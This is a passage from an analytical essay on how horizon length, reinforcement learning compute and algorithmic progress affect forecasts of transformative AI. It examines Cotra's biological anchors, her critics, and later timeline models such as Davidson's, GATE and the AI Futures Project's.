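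The curve predicted the longest run well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 64.5%, and the rate levelled off near 65%. A power law of the kind used for pretraining predicted 100%. The ceiling depended on the method. In an early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

A larger model had a much higher performance ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This fits the view that better pretraining reduces the number of episodes a model needs. It also fits poorly with a formula that assumes a fixed model can always reach the goal with enough data.

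The study provides little evidence about horizon length. Khatri and colleagues compared a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer with one of about 32,000. The longer limit slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate. However, the problems themselves stayed the same, and the model only had more room to think about them. The limits also differ by a factor of only 2.3, while Cotra's medium range alone spans a factor of 1,000. Khatri and colleagues left tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work, so their curves don't show how compute grows between an hour-long task and a month-long one.

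### How much compute goes into it?

Leading developers rarely publish the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The available figures show a rapid rise:

- DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained without human examples of reasoning, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of its pretraining compute.
- OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.
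- A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point.
- In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord estimated in February that reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it equalled pretraining.
- Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

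The last figure is second-hand, and a company that builds on an existing base model may divide its compute quite differently from one that pretrains its own. But *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) also describes the leading labs as intensely focused on expanding reinforcement learning, which it credits with major recent gains.

Reinforcement learning's share of the cost is also larger than its share of compute, because generating long answers leaves much of the hardware's capacity idle. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

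Episodes have grown as well. In 2025, R1's answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes attempts in 2026 as often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. At 0.3 subjective seconds per token, 300,000 tokens is about 25 hours.

None of this comes close to what Cotra's formula requires. The developer who uses as much compute on million-token episodes as on pretraining only doubles its total compute. With a horizon of a million tokens, the formula requires as many episodes as there were tokens in pretraining, which is a million times as many as this developer runs. The average sample in the whole run is still only two tokens long. If H is that average, as Kokotajlo reads it, the horizon would be under a second and would not reflect that half the compute went to episodes lasting several subjective days.

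As defenders can point out, these figures show what developers chose to spend, not what a transformative model needs, and the share could keep rising. But the models trained this way can do day-long software tasks, so the number of episodes has already fallen greatly for that kind of work.

### What keeps the cost down?

The most important factor is probably whether the model already succeeds some of the time. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel points out that the information in a result depends heavily on the pass rate. By the formula above, an attempt provides one bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A model that passes once in a thousand attempts needs nearly 90 times as many attempts to get the same information as one that passes half the time.

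Pretraining raises the pass rate. Developers now also add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work it will later practise. Mid-training gives the model dense feedback on behaviour that ordinary web text rarely contains. It also makes the horizon argument harder to settle, because models still learn to do long tasks partly through next-token prediction.

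Rewards for intermediate steps, such as the frequent checks in a long software task, could help even more, but Patel notes that DeepSeek had trouble developing them for language models. Automatic checking is more widely used. It lets a developer score millions of attempts without paying people to read them, but a pass-or-fail test at the end of an attempt still provides only one bit of information.

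Curricula that move from short tasks to long ones keep the pass rate up as the work gets harder. The experiments with chained school problems showed that this can beat training on single problems with the same compute. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, measured a direct saving from adjusting the length of episodes. Their method sets the maximum number of actions in an attempt according to how many the model has recently needed to succeed:

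**new limit = 0.9 × old limit + 0.1 × (L₉₀ + 10)**

L₉₀ is the length that 90% of recent successful attempts did not exceed. The extra ten actions leave room to try something harder. Unlike a fixed schedule, the limit can fall as well as rise.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, where a model operates simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify, and on BFCL, which tests how well a model uses software tools over several turns. The table shows average success rates for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

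| Limit on actions per attempt | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Rising in stages from 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Rising steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Adjusted to the model | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

In the middle of training on AppWorld, the adjusted limit used up to 25% fewer tokens per step than a fixed limit. Near the end, it used 11% fewer than the alternative that used the most. The smaller model reached a 50% success rate with 28% fewer tokens in total. A task apparently counted as solved if any of eight attempts worked.

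These savings are useful to a developer but tiny compared with the factors of 1,000 between Cotra's anchors. The method also needs some early successes to work from. It saves compute by cutting off steps the model doesn't need, so it doesn't help with a task that requires thousands of steps.

### Skills that take months to judge

Running an organisation or choosing a research direction lacks most of these advantages. Success may take years to show, no program can check it, and partial results can mislead. Ord cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman's warning that a model would learn very slowly if each project took a month and provided only one bit of information to learn from.

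People don't learn such work from final outcomes alone, though. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who has already started one company. She learned a great deal, mostly from what she saw along the way and hardly at all from whether the company succeeded. Patel thinks it is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI.

His example can support either side of the argument about horizons. It suggests that reinforcement learning on final outcomes is a poor way to acquire this kind of skill, so current methods might need an enormous number of episodes. But it also suggests that an efficient learner would get most of its information from frequent observations. Cotra's reason for long horizons holds only if it takes months to tell whether training has produced such a learner.

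In a later essay, *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data. He thinks developers have mostly made the training data broader and better. If so, models may seem to learn quickly in fields where they have been trained extensively but still learn slowly in a new job.

In Redwood Research's timeline post, the author thinks people use the same skills for tasks that take a few months as for tasks that take a few years, but that the skills for tasks of a day or a week are not enough for this longer work. If so, training might need to cover months but not whole careers. This is an intuition about people, with no measurement behind it.

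One commenter on Ord's paper was more optimistic about learning on the job. A model can already learn within its context, the text it can take in at once, without changing its parameters. At 40,000 tokens a day, three years of experience would come to 44 million tokens, and the million-token contexts of 2025 would hold 25 days. The commenter thought hardware would soon allow much longer contexts and that reinforcement learning might teach models to use them well. Models could also learn to prepare their own training data and practice tasks for each new job, another possibility raised in the same discussion.

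There is little direct evidence for either side. Neither METR's self-contained tasks nor Epoch AI's trial on its own work measured how much a model improves over months in one job.

The compute needed to train a model to use such a context would depend on how often the model gets feedback. An episode of 44 million tokens lasts about five subjective months, which is in Cotra's long range. Even if every token took the same compute to process, a million episodes with a single reward at the end of each would take more than four times as much compute as pretraining on 10^13 tokens. Ten thousand episodes would add about 4% to the pretraining compute. If a manager's weekly comments could serve as rewards, each episode would provide many rewards instead of one, and the horizon would be closer to a week than to three years.

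## How much would the forecast change without the heavier anchors?

Shah and Kokotajlo each put all the probability on the short-horizon anchor in their own versions of Cotra's model. Shah's median for transformative AI was 2041, about ten years earlier than before, and Kokotajlo's was 2031. Both had also changed other inputs, by amounts they remembered as modest. Those other changes must account for the ten years between their results, since both treated horizon length the same way.

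The other inputs can also change the forecast substantially. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute a short-horizon model needs every three years, up to a total reduction by a factor of 30 to 100. By a rough calculation from these assumptions, a training run that took 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would cost about $370 billion in 2031, but only $3 billion to $9 billion in 2041. A median of 2031 therefore requires bigger budgets, cheaper hardware, faster algorithmic progress or a smaller model than Cotra assumed.

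In his exchange with Shah, Kokotajlo said some people had told him that known techniques could already train a model like GPT-3 with about 100 times less compute. He calculated that a saving of that size would take until about 2037 at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. Shah offered to bet ten to one against a saving of about a thousandfold within a year, but neither of them would bet at those odds against a hundredfold saving by 2030.

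Neither actually believed that short horizons were certain. The table compares their preferred weights with Cotra's.

| | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 20% | 30% | 15% | 35% |
| Shah | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Shah didn't think he and Kokotajlo were far apart. Kokotajlo gave about a 25% chance that a pretrained model that did well on a wide range of tests would have developed general intelligence in the relevant sense, or something close to it. Shah's estimate was 10% to 20%, and he thought the difference could explain half of their disagreement about the weights.

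### Which weights move the median?

The long-horizon anchor has little influence on the median. If we order Cotra's anchors from least compute to most and ignore the overlap between them, the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together hold the first 35% of the probability, and the medium-horizon anchor holds the next 30%. The median therefore falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. Anything above that point affects the median only through its weight, so the median would be the same whether long-horizon training took 10^38 FLOP or 10^48.

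| Change to Cotra's weights | Where the median falls |
|---|---|
| None | In the middle of the medium anchor |
| Long anchor's 15% moves to medium | A third of the way up the medium anchor |
| Long anchor's 15% moves to short | Between the genome and medium anchors |
| Medium anchor's 30% moves to short | Near the top of the short anchor |
| Both move to short | About two-thirds of the way up the short anchor |

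Rejecting only the long-horizon anchor changes the median very little. The medium anchor matters much more, although it is less extreme. By the same method, Shah's weights put the median in the medium anchor and Kokotajlo's put it in the short one, so their disagreement may have mattered more than Shah thought. In the full model, the anchors overlap enough that the median would move gradually rather than jump.

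### Cotra's own revision

In 2022, about two years after finishing the main work on her report, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Horizon length was part of the reason. She had originally imagined a model that could do almost all the work of remote employees, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research and engineering work would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up AI progress and could soon automate the rest of science. This lowered her estimates of both the model's size and its effective horizon length.

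It also weakened her main argument for long horizons, that a transformative model would need meta-learning. She had thought that, without clever tricks, each sample would last about as long as a person takes to learn a typical new skill, which raised her median for H to several subjective hours.

Cotra hadn't seen evidence that such training took less compute than she had thought. Some people cited EfficientZero, a system that learns Atari games from very little play, as evidence that ordinary training could match human efficiency. She replied that EfficientZero took a couple of hours per game to learn facts such as which way the paddle moves, which a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds. She changed her mind because she thought the first transformative models might not need to learn efficiently at all.

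AI research seemed unusually well suited to this. Developers can train on public code, companies' private code and records of engineers' keystrokes. Cotra also thought that most of the reasoning behind a program shows up in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that produced it. A coding model could therefore do familiar kinds of work well enough to speed up AI research, and models that learn more efficiently could come later.

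This argument differs from the one about pretraining. Critics who say that next-word prediction can teach a model to learn new jobs reject Cotra's view of how training works. In 2022 she mostly kept that view but changed her mind about what a model had to do to be transformative. If she is right, the medium and long anchors could still describe the compute needed to train an efficient learner, but that amount would no longer determine when AI becomes transformative.

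She also gave separate weight to scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. This option takes about 1/32 as much compute as her short-horizon anchor, because a language model's horizon is about one subjective second and the anchor's central horizon was 32. She thought the option could include reinforcement learning if that stage needed far less data than pretraining.

Two of her other corrections nearly cancelled each other out. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. But the Chinchilla result raised the compute requirement, because at 20 tokens per parameter, a brain-sized model needs about nine times as many samples as her original formula gives.

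Kokotajlo disagreed about the direction of the second correction. In the comments on the link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, he argued that Chinchilla should shorten timelines overall, because developers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute. Cotra took the model's size from the brain and asked how much data a model of that size would need, so a higher data requirement meant a later date. Someone who starts from a level of performance should expect an earlier date. Starting from performance seems better for this question, since there is no particular reason a transformative model must have as many parameters as Cotra derived from the brain.

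It is unclear from her revision how much horizon length contributed to the ten-year change, because she also cited faster progress on some benchmarks than forecasters had expected and the possibility that profitable AI would attract more research spending.

### How many years is a factor of 1,000?

The effect of horizon length on the date depends on how quickly effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer can afford, multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since some starting year. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a training run that takes 1,000 times as much becomes affordable after

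**years = log(1,000) / log(g)**

Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the growth that Cotra and Tom Davidson expected with Epoch AI's later figures. Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023, and the comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 review of that version.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
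| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 comes from dividing the expected total by the expected algorithmic progress. It seems to be a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.

At 10.7-fold annual growth, it takes 2.9 years to cover the factor of 1,000 between Cotra's central short and medium horizons. At the expected 3.6-fold growth, it takes 5.4 years. If spending stopped growing and only Cotra's assumed trends in hardware and algorithms continued, it would take 11 to 14 years. A dispute about H that in 2020 seemed to shift the forecast by a decade therefore shifts it by about three years at recent growth rates, but it could become important again if investment stalls.

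### Was horizon length the main mistake?

Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she said was the part of her model she had researched least. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. For most anchors, she assumed a slower halving of every two to three years, partly because researchers can work directly on improving a narrow benchmark but can't yet do so for a transformative task. Alexander writes that later research suggested progress is instead faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements.

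This error compounds. After six years, growth of 200% a year gives about 150 times as much algorithmic improvement as growth of 30%. After ten years it gives about 4,300 times as much, which is more than the difference between the short and medium horizons.

The next table shows when effective compute would reach the median of each neural network anchor, assuming constant growth from about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020.

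| Anchor | Median requirement | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 2047 | 2035 |

If the forecast starts with the medium horizon and the slower growth rate, correcting the growth rate alone brings the date forward by about ten years, and switching to the short horizon alone brings it forward by about six. Switching to the short horizon after correcting the growth rate brings it forward by only about three more years. Cotra's overall median was later than 2041, presumably in part because she didn't expect spending to keep growing so quickly for two decades.

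Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was the larger error. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to 2030. A forecaster could have kept Cotra's medium horizon, corrected the growth rates and still reached about the same date as Kokotajlo did with short horizons. So even if a shorter forecast turns out to be accurate, its author may still have been wrong about H.

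The short and medium horizon medians differ by three and a half orders of magnitude, and the short and long medians by seven, so Alexander goes too far when he argues that these differences barely matter in a forecast that crosses twelve orders of magnitude. He is more convincing when he points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium anchor hardly changes the result. But this depends on Cotra's weights, and it doesn't hold if most of the probability moves in one direction, as her critics propose.

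He also argues that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people hours and yet AI is not transformative. But he confuses a finished model's time horizon with the effective horizon length of its training. If anything, success at long tasks supports short-horizon training as a route to transformative AI.

Cotra allowed for great uncertainty about horizon length but very little about algorithmic progress, which turned out to matter more. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that she made the model overconfident by giving single values to core variables such as algorithmic progress. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander considered current in 2026.

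### How close are today's training runs?

Even the short-horizon anchor requires far more raw computation than anyone has used. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold every year since GPT-3, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The short anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP is about 50,000 times as much as those runs would use, and the medium anchor's is more than a hundred million times as much.

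However, Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. After six years of threefold yearly improvement, 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is about a sixtieth of the short anchor's median and about half the 3 × 10^29 implied by a horizon of one second. By this measure, the option Cotra added in 2022, a language model scaled up to the size of a brain, is within about a year's growth.

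These figures are too rough to test any of the anchors. One growth rate can't describe algorithmic progress on every task, and the Chinchilla correction alone would raise the requirements about ninefold. But the figures do show that the absence of transformative AI in 2026 is no evidence against short horizons, because effective compute is only now approaching the range in which such AI would be likely under the short-horizon anchor.

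The medium anchor is also hard to test in this way. Its median is still about 200,000 times current effective compute. If effective compute keeps growing at recent rates, that anchor implies that AI that greatly speeds up economic growth is probably about five years away. The two anchors' predictions therefore begin to differ clearly only in the next few years.

### What could replace H?

Shah objected to dropping H because forecasters would then need another way to represent how difficult a task is. They have tried several substitutes.

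In a review of Cotra's draft in April 2020, David Roodman made one of the earliest proposals for combining the frameworks differently. He objected that she averaged frameworks that contradict one another, although they are all meant to estimate the same quantity. If they were independent measurements, it would be right to multiply their probability curves. Two equally wide bell curves centred on 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP would combine into one centred on about 3 × 10^34, even if neither gave that value much probability.

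Several commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses rather than measurements, because short and long horizons can't both describe how developers will train the first transformative model. This seems right, and it makes Cotra's weighted average the natural way to combine the anchors.

Roodman's constructive proposal doesn't depend on that criticism. He suggested a single framework with two levels of training. At the lower level, a network adjusts its parameters, much as an animal learns during its life. At the upper level, researchers or evolution search for a better design, and each complete lower-level training run contributes to one step of that search. In the simplest version,

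**total compute = number of designs tested × compute per training run**

If a training run takes 10^27 FLOP, testing 10,000 designs takes 10^31 FLOP and testing 10 million takes 10^34. Slow feedback is now part of the search for a learning algorithm, which is where Byrnes thought it belonged in the analogy with evolution. But the number of designs is as hard to estimate as H was. The formula also uses the compute of a full-sized training run for each test, although researchers usually try out ideas on much smaller models.

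Davidson's model keeps more of Cotra's approach. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both his model and Epoch AI's later GATE take their training requirement from the biological anchors. Davidson then divides AI research and development into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more of these tasks.

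This allows some tasks to become automatable much earlier than others because they differ in difficulty. But it assumes that all tasks can be ranked on a single scale of effective compute, and H still affects the requirement at the top of that scale. Alexander reports that Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives Davidson's original forecast as 2040. With more recent data, the same model produces medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median is 2034.

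The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, no longer uses the brain to set the requirement. Its model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons, relates them to effective compute, and estimates when the horizons will reach the level such an AI would need.

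This replaces an unmeasured property of training with a measured property of finished models, but someone still has to choose the threshold. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, raising the required time horizon by a factor of 1,000 delays the forecast by three years, almost exactly as much as raising H by the same factor does at recent growth rates. The plausible range for the threshold is probably much narrower than nine orders of magnitude, which is an improvement. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They also say that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will get faster as compute grows, and that the answer can change the forecast greatly.

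They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. If U is the speed-up, they assume that U − 1 grows exponentially. With a doubling time of d months, the wait is

**months = d × log₂[(U at the milestone − 1) / (U today − 1)]**

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 at the time and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. These estimates give a forecast of 21 months, or May 2028. The table keeps the doubling time at five months and varies the two speed-ups.

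| Speed-up today | Months until a speed-up of 20 | Months until a speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 |

The choice of threshold now changes the forecast by only a few months. The present speed-up from AI matters more, and it is hard to measure. METR found values between 1.04 and 1.2 but warned that they were probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in its study. Anthropic employees reported an average of about 4, which may be too high.

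A third method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relates the leading company's revenue to an index of AI capabilities and includes a guess at how much revenue the company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The method assumes that revenue will keep following capabilities, although revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of a company's hardware is used to serve customers.

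The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Their medians for the Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These dates can't be compared directly with Cotra's 2050, since automating coding requires much less than making the economy grow ten times faster.

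Using measured abilities didn't prevent large surprises either. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI might account for about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this meant AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance, and they couldn't establish why their model had been wrong. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

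If AI is speeding up its own development this much, the speedup supports Cotra's 2022 view that models can accelerate AI research before they learn new jobs as efficiently as people. It doesn't show that short-horizon training alone was enough, because developers also trained these models with a lot of reinforcement learning. The new methods answer Shah's objection only for work that someone has measured. Forecasters can use them to give one date for automating coding and a later one for automating the choice of research directions, but they have no comparable measurements for most of the other jobs that Cotra's original definition covered.
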